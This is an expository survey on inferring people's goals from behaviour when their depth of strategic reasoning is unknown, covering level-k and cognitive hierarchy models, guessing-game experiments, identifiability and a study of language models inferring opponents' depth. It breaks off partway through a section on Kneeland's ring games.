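# Inferring Human Goals When Their Depth of Strategic Reasoning Is Unknown

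## Inferring goals from behaviour, and what depth means

Preference inference means estimating a person's goals (what they are trying to bring about) from their choices. Economists use it to forecast how people would respond to changes such as a lower car tax. Computer scientists use it to train machines on human examples when nobody can write the goal down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both traditions and find that they have converged on much the same mathematics. In both, a choice is evidence about goals only when combined with an account of how the person chooses. When other people are involved, that account must include what the person expected them to do.

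One example is a motorway merge from recorded traffic, described in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023). The car joining the road is ahead of a car in the main lane but slower. The joining car accelerates, the main-lane car slows, and the joining car goes in first. The driver who slowed may have wanted a calm journey and not minded losing a few seconds. Or the driver may have been in a great hurry and braked only because the other car was clearly coming in anyway. The braking looks the same in both cases, but the two explanations differ in what the driver expected the other car to do as well as in what the driver wanted.

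People often guess at others' goals from their behaviour, and they sometimes guess wrong. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes a video in which a self-driving car slowed and then stopped for 11 seconds beside a family at the kerb. The family began to cross, the car moved off again, and they jumped back onto the pavement.

### From an act to a goal

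The inference starts from a list of candidate goals. Each candidate is a reward function (economists say utility function), a rule that assigns every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person likes better. For each candidate one then works out how a person with those goals would act. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the assumptions behind this step the behavioural model. Finally, Bayes' rule turns the prediction around, from "how likely is this act, given the goal" to "how likely is this goal, given the act":

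P(goal | act) = P(act | goal) × P(goal) / P(act)

Here P(goal) is the prior, the probability the observer gave that goal before seeing anything.

The most common behavioural model is noisy choice. If V(a) is the value of action a to the person, then

P(a) = exp(α·V(a)) / Σ_b exp(α·V(b)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. Better actions are more likely but not certain. The number α sets how reliably the person picks the better one: at α = 0 choice is random, and as α grows without limit the person always picks the best. The formula goes by several names: softmax, multinomial logit, Boltzmann rationality and, in game theory, (logit) quantal response. Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, read α as the level of rationality that the observer attributes to the person, which is a useful reminder that somebody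 has to supply it.

Suppose the main-road driver can brake or hold speed, and is either patient or hurried. Braking is worth −1 to a patient driver and −3 to a hurried one, and holding speed is worth −2 to both. With α = 1, the patient driver brakes with probability e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁻²) ≈ 0.73, and the hurried driver with probability e⁻³/(e⁻³ + e⁻²) ≈ 0.27. An observer who thought the two types equally likely and then saw the car brake would put the probability that the driver is patient at 0.73. That probability would be 0.95 with α = 3, and would stay at 0.5 with α = 0, because a random act carries no information. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) points out that, at the other extreme, a perfectly reliable choice becomes a hard constraint, so the true reward function must rank the chosen option at least as high as every alternative.

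The result of this formula depends only on α times the differences in value. Adding 10 to every value doesn't change it, and neither does doubling α while halving every value.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is preference inference for sequences of actions. In 1998, the computer scientist Stuart Russell defined the task as finding the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and of what it senses, and a model of the environment. The value of an action now includes the rewards that follow from it later, and the observer multiplies the probabilities of all the actions in the sequence. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put this in the Bayesian form above. They wanted a whole probability distribution because more than one reward function usually explains the same behaviour. In their four-state example, a single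 pattern of movement makes sense if the reward lies in any one of three states.

The Bayesian method can use any behavioural model. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that a different model just gives a different likelihood, P(act | goal). This is convenient, but it also means that the inference can be carried out just as easily with a wrong model as with a right one. According to Skalse and Abate, most current IRL algorithms assume that people choose optimally or follow one of two noisy versions of optimal choice.

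### What the driver expected

The −2 payoff for holding speed depends on the driver's belief about what the ramp car will do. Suppose a near miss has a payoff of −4 for each driver, and happens if the main-road driver holds speed and the ramp car comes in. If the ramp car yields, holding speed has a payoff of 0. A main-road driver who thinks the ramp car has a 50% chance of coming in therefore expects a payoff of −2 from holding speed. Braking causes a delay, which has a payoff of −1 for the patient driver and −3 for the hurried one, whatever the ramp car does.

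This is a game in the technical sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes a game as a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a utility function for each player over the combinations of actions they might all take. A belief about another player is a probability for each thing that player might do. *On Trustworthy Decision-Making Process of Human Drivers* (2022) describes a merging driver who cannot observe the other driver's intention directly, so estimates from speed and distance how likely the other car is to yield and updates that estimate during the manoeuvre.

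A best response is the action that best serves a player's goals, given such a belief. If p is the probability that the ramp car comes in, braking is the best response whenever 4p exceeds the driver's penalty for delay. So the patient driver should brake when p exceeds 1/4, and the hurried driver when it exceeds 3/4.

With noisy choice at α = 1, the same act of braking supports quite different conclusions depending on the belief behind it:

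| Driver's belief that the ramp car comes in | Patient driver brakes | Hurried driver brakes | Chance the driver is patient, after braking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p = 0 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| p = 1 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

If the driver was sure that the ramp car would come in, braking is almost no evidence of patience, since nearly anyone would brake. Braking is the strongest evidence of patience in the top row, where it is a mistake for both drivers but a much smaller one for the patient driver.

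Siebinga and colleagues object to treating merging drivers as rational utility maximisers. Their model gives each driver a plan, a belief about where the other car will be, and a personal limit on risk, and the driver changes the plan when the risk passes that limit. They may well be right, but in their model a driver's behaviour still depends on both what the driver wants and what the driver believes about the other car, so an observer using it has the same problem of telling the two apart.

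One source of p is reasoning about the other driver's reasoning ("I think that you think..."). Strategic depth is the number of steps a person takes in this chain. The chain has to start from the behaviour of someone who does no such reasoning, which is called the level-0 anchor. In *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) use drivers who treat other cars as stationary objects. The merge example here uses a simpler driver, who drives on regardless.

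A main-road driver who reasons one step expects the ramp driver to drive on regardless, so p = 1 and the best response is to brake. A main-road driver who reasons two steps expects the ramp driver to reason one step, and so to yield because they assume the main-road car will drive on regardless. Then p = 0, and the best response is to hold speed. Both drivers follow a level-k model, in which each player assumes everyone else reasons exactly one step fewer than they do. In cognitive hierarchy models, players expect a mixture of all the lower depths, so a two-step driver who thinks the ramp driver is equally likely to reason zero steps or one has p = 0.5.

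### Four ways to fall short of the ideal

An ideal chooser knows the facts, foresees the consequences, predicts other people correctly and makes no errors in acting. Limited strategic depth is one departure from this ideal. Two drivers who know everything about the road and each other's cars, and who make a single decision without error, can still both brake because each reasoned one step and expected the other to drive on. Tian and colleagues found a similar stand-off in simulation when they assumed that everyone reasons one step. Shallow reasoning does no harm, though, when its prediction about the other person happens to be correct. For example, a one-step driver is right to brake for a ramp driver who drives on regardless.

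Planning depth is the number of future steps a person looks ahead in their own sequence of actions, and it can be short with nobody else in sight. Think of a driver on an empty road who takes the lane that is clear for the next few seconds, although it ends at roadworks the driver knows about. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, model a planner of depth h as someone who adds up the rewards of the next h steps,

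r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ... + γ^(h−1)·r_(h−1),

and relies on a learned estimate for everything beyond. The discount factor γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for a little less. In the highway driving task they study, they allow depths of 12 to 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. Short planning differs from impatience. A low γ shrinks distant rewards smoothly, whereas a low h takes them out of the explicit sum altogether. (Chess tangles planning depth with strategic depth, since looking four moves ahead includes predicting the opponent's replies.)

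People make random errors even in choices that involve no other people and no planning ahead. Someone who prefers soup to salad, and knows what both are, sometimes presses the wrong button on the ordering screen. α was meant to capture such errors, but the noisy-choice formula can also describe a person who makes no mistakes. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, choices look random only because the person is swayed by passing considerations that the observer cannot see. Both accounts lead to the same formula, so an observer cannot tell from choice frequencies alone whether someone made a mistake or had a hidden reason.

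Noise is also a poor model of systematic errors. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats each cigarette as a noisy expression of preference may predict the next one very well and still be wrong about what the person values. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) makes the stronger general claim that if noisy choice cannot explain what people do even when their reward is known, nobody can use it to infer the right reward from behaviour alone.

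The fourth departure is false belief about facts. In an example from Evans and colleagues, a person looking for a meal takes a roundabout route and ends up at a vegetarian cafe. The person may have wanted to eat at a noodle shop on the way and not known that it was closed. In that case, the planning is sound and no other player is involved. But the person may instead have known about the closure and gone the long way round to avoid a tempting donut shop, or the route may just reflect noise.

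False beliefs need to be distinguished carefully from limited strategic depth, because a one-step driver facing a more thoughtful one also believes something false. Telling the walker that the shop is closed corrects the mistake, but the one-step driver could know every fact about the road, the cars and even the other driver's wishes and still predict the other driver wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction between uncertainty about the structure of a game and uncertainty about what the other players will do and think. Mistaken facts and shallow reasoning can produce identical data. A driver who reasons very deeply but wrongly thinks the ramp car's brakes have failed will brake just as the one-step driver does.

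### Whether the data could settle it

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely, so identifiability does not depend on sample size. If two reward functions produce the same behaviour, they produce the same data, and no method that uses only those data can tell them apart (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, 2026).

Behaviour does not uniquely determine a person's goals, even when the observer knows exactly how the person chooses. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated this as a key difficulty, since many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. Rawat and Rust give an example in which the reward of each action equals the logarithm of the frequency with which the person takes it. Under noisy choice (with α = 1), this reward fits any behaviour perfectly, but it need not be what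 the person wants, and it can predict the wrong behaviour once the environment changes.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, like the 10 added to every value. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) therefore aims to recover a reward function that leads to approximately the same best responses as the true one, rather than the exact function. By its count, exact recovery is impossible when the number of actions the player has, minus one, is smaller than the number of unknown weights in the reward. The merge has two actions, so it allows one comparison, which reveals a single number, 4p minus the cost of delay. That number depends on two unknowns, the cost of delay and the depth of reasoning that produced p.

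The hurried driver who reasons one step (p = 1) brakes with probability 0.73, and so does the patient driver who reasons two steps and expects an even mixture (p = 0.5). We could estimate that probability very precisely from a million recordings of this merge and still be unable to tell which combination of goal and reasoning depth produced it.

A person's goals, g, and depth, k (strategic, planning or both), together determine their choice probabilities, F(g, k). With unlimited data, an observer could learn one set of choice probabilities, P. The question is which pairs (g, k) satisfy F(g, k) = P.

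If exactly one pair of goal and depth fits the observed behaviour, the pair is identifiable. If several pairs fit but others are ruled out, the pair is partially identified. For instance, the observer may learn that a driver is either hurried and shallow or patient and deeper, but not hurried and deeper. In the worst case, every candidate goal fits at some depth and every depth fits with some goal, so the observer can determine neither. Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 for something close to this worst case, but with the person's whole way of planning unknown instead of just their depth of reasoning. The remaining pairs may also share the same goals and differ only in depth, which would be enough for a system that only needs to infer the person's goals.

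## How deeply people reason about one another in experiments

An observer of the merge knows neither what the driver wants nor how many steps the driver reasons. Experimental economists remove the first unknown by paying people according to how a game turns out and assuming that they want only the money. The economists should then be able to infer how deeply people reason from their choices. The best-known estimates of strategic depth all rest on that assumption about goals.

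### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a fixed prize. A level-0 player picks at random, guessing 50 on average. A level-1 player expects the others to do that and guesses two-thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player expects the others to guess 33 and guesses 22, and a level-3 player expects 22 and guesses 15. If this reasoning continues indefinitely, the guesses approach 0. Everyone guessing 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the others' choices.

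Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran this version with 67 people in four groups, for a prize of 20 German marks (about $13). In the first round, nobody guessed 0, and the average guess was about 37. Nearly half of the guesses were close to 33 or 22, and no more than a tenth were at the third step or beyond. Two-thirds of 37 is about 25, so the level-2 players, who guessed about 22, did well, and anyone who guessed the equilibrium of 0 would have lost.

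Each group played four rounds and saw the average after each one. The guesses fell steadily, but people were mostly taking the same two steps from a lower starting point rather than reasoning more deeply. When Nagel measured each guess from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common depth stayed at two steps throughout.

Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2010) point out in *Strategic Thinking* that a guess of 22 also has another explanation. A player might notice that two-thirds of the average can never exceed 67, rule out all higher numbers, and assume that the others spread their guesses evenly from 0 to 67. Their average would then be 33, and the best response would again be 22, so an experimenter who sees only one guess per person cannot tell which way the player reasoned.

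### The models in symbols

Let π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on be the choice probabilities of players at each level. In the standard level-k model, π₀ gives every action the same probability, and for every k ≥ 1

π_k = BR(π_(k−1)),

where BR is the best response to an opponent who plays with the probabilities in brackets. Researchers who fit the model to data usually add some chance of error.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, let each player allow for all the lower levels at once. If f(j) is the share of level-j players in the population, a level-k player believes that an opponent is at level j with probability

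g_k(j) = f(j) / (f(0) + f(1) + ... + f(k−1)) for j < k,

and that nobody is at level k or above. So players are right about the relative numbers of shallower thinkers and wrong in thinking that there are no others. For the shares, Camerer and colleagues use a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ)·τ^k / k!,

whose single parameter τ is the average number of steps. Under this formula f(k)/f(k−1) equals τ/k, so each further step is relatively rarer than the one before. They chose it partly because working memory should make every extra step harder.

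The two models give different guesses from level 2 upwards:

| Level | Guess, level-k | Guess, cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 (average) | 50 (average) |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |

In the cognitive hierarchy column, a level-2 player expects level-0 and level-1 opponents in the ratio 1 to 1.5. The player therefore expects an average of 40 and guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7. Guesses in this column level off just above 22 as the level rises. A person who guesses 22 is therefore an extremely deep thinker in this model but a two-step thinker in the other, even though the game, the goal and the anchor are the same.

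Quantal level-k, which Stahl and Wilson introduced in 1994, adds noisy choice. Let QR(π; α) be the noisy-choice formula, with the value of each action worked out against an opponent who plays π. Then

π₁ = QR(π₀; α₁) and π₂ = QR(π̂₁; α₂), where π̂₁ = QR(π₀; α̂₁).

Here π̂₁ is what a level-2 player thinks level-1 players do. The level-2 player knows that level-1 players make errors but may misjudge how many, so α̂₁ can differ from α₁. The predicted behaviour of the population is a weighted sum of π₀, π₁ and π₂. With three values of α and two free weights, the model has five parameters to estimate.

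### How many people stop at each level

In *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) wanted enough data on each person to identify directly the rule that person reasoned by. Their 88 subjects each played 16 different guessing games, with a new partner every time and no feedback. Each player had their own range of allowed guesses and their own target, and earned more the closer their guess came to their target multiplied by their partner's guess.

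Suppose your range is 300 to 500 and your target is 0.7, while your partner's range is 100 to 900 and their target is 1.5. At level 1, you expect your partner to guess 500 on average, so you guess 350. At level 2, you expect your partner to guess 1.5 times your midpoint of 400, which is 600, so you guess 420. At level 3, you expect your partner to guess 1.5 times your level 1 guess of 350, which is 525, so you guess 367.5. The equilibrium guess is 500. Your guess rises from level 1 to level 2 and then falls at level 3, and over 16 such games each rule produces a different sequence of guesses.

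Of the 88 people, 43 matched one rule exactly in at least 7 of the 16 games: 20 at level 1, 12 at level 2, 3 at level 3, and 8 who made equilibrium guesses. Each game allowed between 200 and 800 different whole-number guesses, so matching this often could hardly be luck. The matches are also good evidence about goals, because the rules assume that people care only about their own expected earnings, and a generous or cautious person would be unlikely to make the same guesses so often. It therefore seems safe to assume that the 35 people who matched a level wanted the money. This remains an assumption for the other 45, who fit the rules less well.

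Camerer and colleagues estimated τ for many games and groups of people. Across 60 games of several kinds, the median estimate was 1.55, and half of the estimates lay between 0.98 and 2.21. They concluded that a τ of 1.5 would give reliable predictions in new games. In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) fitted the same model to 13,863 choices from ten earlier studies and estimated with 99% confidence that τ was between 0.51 and 0.59.

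These estimates imply very different populations:

| Estimate | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costa-Gomes and Crawford, best-fitting rule for everyone | 0% | 49% | 23% | 3% | 25% |
| Costa-Gomes and Crawford, after a stricter test | 0% | 31% | 19% | 1% | 49% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 | 22% | 33% | 25% | 13% | 7% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 0.55 | 58% | 32% | 9% | 2% | under 1% |

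("Others" includes equilibrium players, levels above 3 and, in the second row, the 34% of people whom the test left unclassified.)

The biggest disagreement is over level 0. Costa-Gomes and Crawford model mistakes with a separate error term and find no level-0 players. In the Poisson model, players above level 0 never make mistakes, so any choice that the higher levels cannot explain has to count as level-0 play. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement, in which case a low τ may reflect how often people err more than how deeply they reason.

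The estimates also depend on which rules the analyst allows. According to Crawford and colleagues, Stahl and Wilson's 1994 analysis put 18 of 40 people at level 2. A year later, in a closely related experiment, Stahl and Wilson added a "Worldly" type, who responds to a mixture of level-1 and equilibrium players. This time, only 1 of 48 people was clearly classified as level 2, and 17 were classified as Worldly. Costa-Gomes and Crawford's richer data gave no sign of a sizeable Worldly group, so the earlier result was probably the better one. In all the estimates, though, few people reason more than three steps.

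### Is depth a stable trait?

If each person had a fixed depth, a system could measure it once, in a game with known payoffs, and then use it to infer goals elsewhere. Estimates differ between groups, which is consistent with fixed depths, but the differences may also reflect what people expect of their opponents. In guessing games, Camerer and colleagues estimated τ at 3.7 for game theorists, 3.0 for students at the California Institute of Technology and 2.8 for portfolio managers, but only 1.0 for chief executives and 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds. The game theorists presumably knew that they were playing other game theorists, so their figure mixes skill with those expectations.

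Evidence on the same people in different games is less encouraging. In a study published in 2015, Georganas, Healy and Weber had people play some of Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games as well as "undercutting" games, in which players try to come in just below each other. Crawford and colleagues, who discuss a 2010 draft of the study, report that levels correlated only moderately across games. Sometimes the deeper thinker of two people in one game was the shallower one in another. Crawford and colleagues suspect that the simplified instructions and the lack of a comprehension test weakened the correlation. They may be right, but people in everyday situations also act without anyone checking that they understand the situation.

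Depth can also differ within a single game, depending on what the researcher measures. In an experiment by Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, people chose actions and were also paid to state what they expected their partner to do. Their actions fitted level 1 best, while their stated beliefs were closer to those of level 2. Their actions were best responses to their stated beliefs only 50% to 60% of the time.

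Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, found that a person's role in a game can change how deeply they reason. In their main games, one player wanted the two choices to match in a certain way and the other wanted to avoid this. One of the first player's payoffs varied from game to game. Everyone saw the same games but kept one role throughout. The people with the varying payoff reasoned more deeply, both in these games and in a separate set in which everyone stated beliefs from both sides. Friedman and Ward conclude that the role itself made people think harder and that the habit carried over. A depth measured in one role may therefore be wrong for the same person in another.

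In the largest study, *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) examined how behaviour changes with the game. They collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people in 2,416 games, each with two players and two actions per player. They scored every model by its "completeness", where random guessing gets 0% and a neural network that is free to learn any pattern gets 100%. They then used a second network to adjust parts of a level-k model to each game.

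Noise varied a great deal between games. In complex games, people responded less sharply to differences in payoff, took longer, and were less sure they had chosen well. Games counted as more complex if, for example, best responses took more steps to settle or the payoffs were more unequal. Depth mattered much less. A model that held everyone at level 2 but let noise vary by game reached 96%, and also letting the mix of levels vary raised this only to 97%.

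This doesn't show that depth is constant. With noise free to vary, a model that held everyone at level 3 reached 94%. A variant of quantal response equilibrium, in which players respond noisily to one another with no limit on depth but may be wrong about how noisy the others are, reached 95%. Two steps, three steps and unlimited steps fit almost equally well. When noise can vary, games with two actions per player provide little evidence about depth, so people's depth could vary quite a lot with complexity and these data would show little sign of it.

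### Thinking further when it pays

Depth may also respond to incentives. In Alaoui and Penta's theory of endogenous depth, a person takes another step of reasoning when the step seems worth more than the mental effort it costs. Higher stakes make a step worth more, so people should think further when more money is involved. They should also act on more steps when they expect a sophisticated opponent, since somebody who can reason five steps has no use for them against a player who stops at one. (An observer who sees two steps therefore can't tell at once whether that was the person's limit or the person's opinion of the opponent.)

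Camerer and colleagues similarly suggested that people weigh the benefits of further reasoning against the effort it takes. In their guessing games with an equilibrium of 72, the estimated τ was about twice as high when the prize was $4 per person in each round as when it was $1. This is the predicted direction, but the evidence is thin because only 14 people played for the higher stakes and the 90% confidence intervals for the two estimates overlap.

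If the theory is right, it creates a problem for preference inference, because how much is at stake for a person depends on what the person wants. In the merge, a main-road driver who reasons one step brakes, whether patient or hurried, and one who reasons two steps holds speed. The second step avoids the delay, which saves the patient driver 1 and the hurried driver 3. If the second step costs 2 in mental effort, only the hurried driver has reason to take it. (Nobody knows exactly what a thought is worth before having it, but a hurried driver can tell that more depends on the answer.)

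In this population, if nobody makes random errors, patient drivers brake and hurried ones don't, so an observer who knows how depth and goals are related can be certain that a driver who brakes is patient. A second observer assumes that depth and goals are independent, with half the drivers of each kind reasoning one step and half reasoning two. This observer expects patient and hurried drivers to brake equally often, and so learns nothing about a driver's goal from seeing the car brake. Both observers know the possible goals and depths and how common each one is, but only the first knows that depth and goals are correlated.

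### Predicting behaviour better than equilibrium does

Wright and Leyton-Brown compared the models by how well they predict choices in games not used to fit them. In 82% of their 142 games, every Nash equilibrium assigned zero probability to an action that at least one person chose. They therefore added a chance of random play to the equilibrium predictions, which still did worse than every behavioural model in all but two of the source datasets.

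In some datasets, models with limited depth but simple errors (level-k and cognitive hierarchy) predicted choices better than models with payoff-sensitive noise but no limit on depth, and in others they predicted worse. Quantal level-k, which has both limited depth and payoff-sensitive noise, predicted best overall. This is fairly strong evidence that shallow reasoning and noisy choice are separate, and that fitting a model with only one of them will lead to mistaking the effects of one for the other. But the best-fitting parameters of quantal level-k did not make sense as descriptions of how people think, so a model can predict choices well and still be wrong about how deeply people reason. Wright and Leyton-Brown found that a simpler variant, closer to cognitive hierarchy, predicted better still.

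Zhu and colleagues also found that equilibrium performed much worse than a model with level-1 reasoning, noise and risk aversion, reaching 24% completeness against 82%. Without risk aversion, the model reached 77.5%. Participants were playing for a bonus of at most 50 cents, so it is a little surprising that risk mattered at all. This hints that expected earnings don't quite describe people's goals, even in the laboratory.

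In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) found less support for the cognitive hierarchy model. They defined a family of 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 at random, and had 4,500 people play them. They also built AI agents by instructing a language model to reason strategically to various degrees. In the average game, the agents assigned 1.38 times more probability to people's actual choices than equilibrium did, and 1.48 times more than cognitive hierarchy did. By that measure, cognitive hierarchy had no advantage over equilibrium. Many of the games had an action that was best whatever the other player did, which may have helped equilibrium, because it is most accurate when players don't need to predict one another.

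### Where the chain starts

The main criticism of all these models is that the analyst chooses the level-0 anchor. Even Crawford and colleagues, who favour level-k models, call the choice of level 0 "the main issue" in defining one. The choice is hard to check by watching people play, because hardly anyone seems to be at level 0. The anchor is mostly an assumption that level-1 players make about how everyone else plays.

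Changing the assumed starting point, or anchor, can change the depth of reasoning assigned to every player. In a version of Nagel's game in which the target is half of the average, a guess of 25 is one step from an anchor of 50 but two steps from an anchor of 100, and a guess of 12.5 is two steps from 50 but three from 100. Nagel could reject 100 as the anchor because she had also run sessions with other targets. With a target of two-thirds, a chain from 100 goes to 67, 44 and 30, which does not match where the guesses clustered. With a target of four-thirds, a chain from 100 stays there, but the median first guess was 66, almost exactly one step from 50.

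Some games have a natural anchor. In the 11–20 money request game, which Arad and Rubinstein published in 2012, two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus. Someone who ignores the other player will ask for 20. One step of reasoning leads to 19, two steps to 18 and three to 17. Manning and Horton gave AI agents instructions for different depths of reasoning and found a mixture of agents that closely matched Arad and Rubinstein's original data, from fewer than 200 people. That mixture also predicted people's choices in variants of the game better than agents without such instructions did.

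Level-0 anchors are harder to justify when the options have distinctive labels. In hide-and-seek games, one player picks a place to hide and the other picks a place to look. Crawford and Iriberri (2007) proposed that level-0 players are drawn to places that stand out. Wolff (2017) ran four experiments to measure which places people find salient. The model no longer explained behaviour when the measured salience replaced the assumed salience. A modified version, in which players follow salience only when payoffs are equal, fitted the hide-and-seek data well but failed in a game where both players want to choose different options from each other.

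There is some direct evidence that people reason from an anchor, a belief about how unstrategic players would choose. Burchardi and Penczynski had pairs of teammates discuss their choices by text message, and judged from the messages that more than half started from such a belief. It only sometimes matched the standard assumption that unstrategic players choose at random.

For an observer of the merge, the anchor matters as much as the number of steps. The merge example starts the chain from drivers who press on. If real drivers start instead by assuming that others give way, the results are reversed, so one step leads to holding speed and two steps to braking. An observer who knew a driver's depth exactly but assumed the wrong anchor would predict the opposite of what the driver does.

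## Reading depth from choices when goals are known

Even when a player's goals are known, an observer can learn the player's depth only if players at different depths choose different actions, and in many games they don't.

### Depths that look alike

In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) turn this into a condition on games. A game distinguishes depths up to K if the actions a₀, a₁, ..., a_K are all different, where a_k is the action that a level-k player chooses.

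Their example of a game where choices don't fully reveal depth is about bargaining. Two people divide a pool of items by each claiming a bundle. If the claims are compatible, both get what they claimed, and otherwise both get nothing. Say the pool is three books and two hats, and a level-0 player claims two books and one hat. Anyone who places some value on every item should claim whatever the other person leaves, so a level-1 player claims one book and one hat. A level-2 player expects that and claims the remaining two books and one hat, the same as the level-0 player. For any pool q and level-0 claim s, level 1 claims q − s and level 2 claims q − (q − s) = s, however much either player prefers books to hats. An observer who knows the level-0 claim therefore learns only whether a player's depth is odd or even.

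The merge has the same flaw. A main-road driver who reasons one step brakes, but one who drives on regardless and one who reasons two steps both hold their speed.

Zhang and Sarkar built a game without this problem, Ring 11–20, by adapting the 11–20 money request game. Five players form a ring, and each names a whole number from 1 to 20. A player earns that number, plus 10 for naming exactly 3 less than the left-hand neighbour, plus 3 for naming exactly 7 more than the right-hand neighbour. A level-0 player ignores the neighbours and names 20. A level-1 player expects 20 on both sides and names 17, for 27 points. Levels 2 and 3 go down by another 3 each time, to 14 and 11. Against neighbours who name 11, going down again would earn 8 + 10 = 18, which is less than the 20 points available for ignoring the bonuses. Naming 18 earns 18 + 3 = 21, so that is what level 4 does. The whole sequence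 is

20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13,

and then 20 again. Each depth from 0 to 9 has its own number. The upward jumps also catch players who spot the pattern early and keep subtracting 3 without thinking about their neighbours, since at level 4 they would name 8.

At depth 10 the sequence returns to 20, and some repetition is unavoidable in any game with finitely many actions. If the chain of best responses passes through n different actions, at least two of the n + 1 depths from 0 to n must share an action. Because each action determines the next, the chain repeats in a loop after depth n − 1, so the observer can tell depths apart only up to that point. In the merge, n is 2, so the limit is depth 1.

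Adding actions raises the ceiling only if the chain includes them. Zhang and Sarkar also use a version of the 11–20 game with 21 possible requests, from 50 to 70, where the big bonus goes to whoever asks for exactly 2 less than the other player. The chain includes only the even numbers, so the ceiling is 10 instead of 20. Nagel's guessing game has no ceiling if players may use decimals, but the guesses get closer together at higher levels. Level 8 guesses 1.95 and level 9 guesses 1.30, so a very small error would hide the difference. Several games together can reveal a player's level better than any one of them, which is why Costa-Gomes and Crawford had each person play 16.

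### Inferring a level from 30 actions

Zhang and Sarkar used Ring 11–20 and three other games to test four language models, all of which newer models have since overtaken. In one condition, they described the opponent's level to the model, from level 0 to level 9. In another, they let the model look up 30 of the opponent's past actions and work out the level for itself. These opponents followed the noisy-choice formula, with three different amounts of noise. An answer counted as correct if it was the action exactly one level above the opponent's. The table gives the results for the least noisy opponents:

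| Game | Told the level: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Told the level: Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek v4 Pro | Shown 30 actions: all four models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11–20 variant | 49% | 89–91% | 81–91% |
| Ring 11–20 | 41% | 71–87% | 55–66% |
| All-pay auction | 54% | 88–93% | 10–18% |
| Demand game | 49% | 84–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

When told the level, Sonnet worked out each best response correctly but usually stopped one step short at the greater depths.

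Zhang and Sarkar conclude that models are much worse at inferring depth from play than at reasoning from a stated depth, but much of that gap probably comes from the scoring. In the auction, both players bid from 0 to 10, both pay their bids, and the higher bidder wins 12. A level-3 opponent's best bid is 3, so the scoring accepts only a reply of 4. But even the least noisy level-3 opponent bids 3 only about 63% of the time, and mostly bids higher otherwise. Against this opponent, a bid of 5 earns about 5.9 on average, while a bid of 4 earns about 5.0. A model that read the record perfectly and chose the most profitable reply would therefore bid 5 and be marked wrong, one level off. Accepting answers within one level raises the auction scores to between 78% and 90%. In the demand game, the same calculation for a level-3 opponent gives a best reply of 13, but the scoring accepts only 16.

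The models' written reasoning supports this reading. The action that the models said they expected closely followed the opponent's true level with the least noisy opponents, but not with noisier ones.

An observer of people can make the same mistake. Someone who bids 5 in this auction may be a level-5 player, or a level-4 player who allows for the other person's errors. To tell which, the observer needs to know how much noise the player expects, as well as the payoffs and the anchor.

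### Measuring depth without an anchor

Every inference so far has relied on knowing where the chain of reasoning starts. Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, avoided this by measuring orders of rationality instead of levels. A first-order rational player chooses a best response to whatever they believe about the other players. A second-order rational player also believes that the others are rational, a third-order rational player also believes that the others believe their own opponents are rational, and so on.

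Her games have four players in a ring. Each player's payoff depends on their own action and the next player's, where player 1 comes after player 4. Player 4 has a dominant action, one that is best whatever player 1 does. Each person plays all four positions in two rings, which differ only in player 4's payoffs, so that a different action is dominant for player 4 in each.

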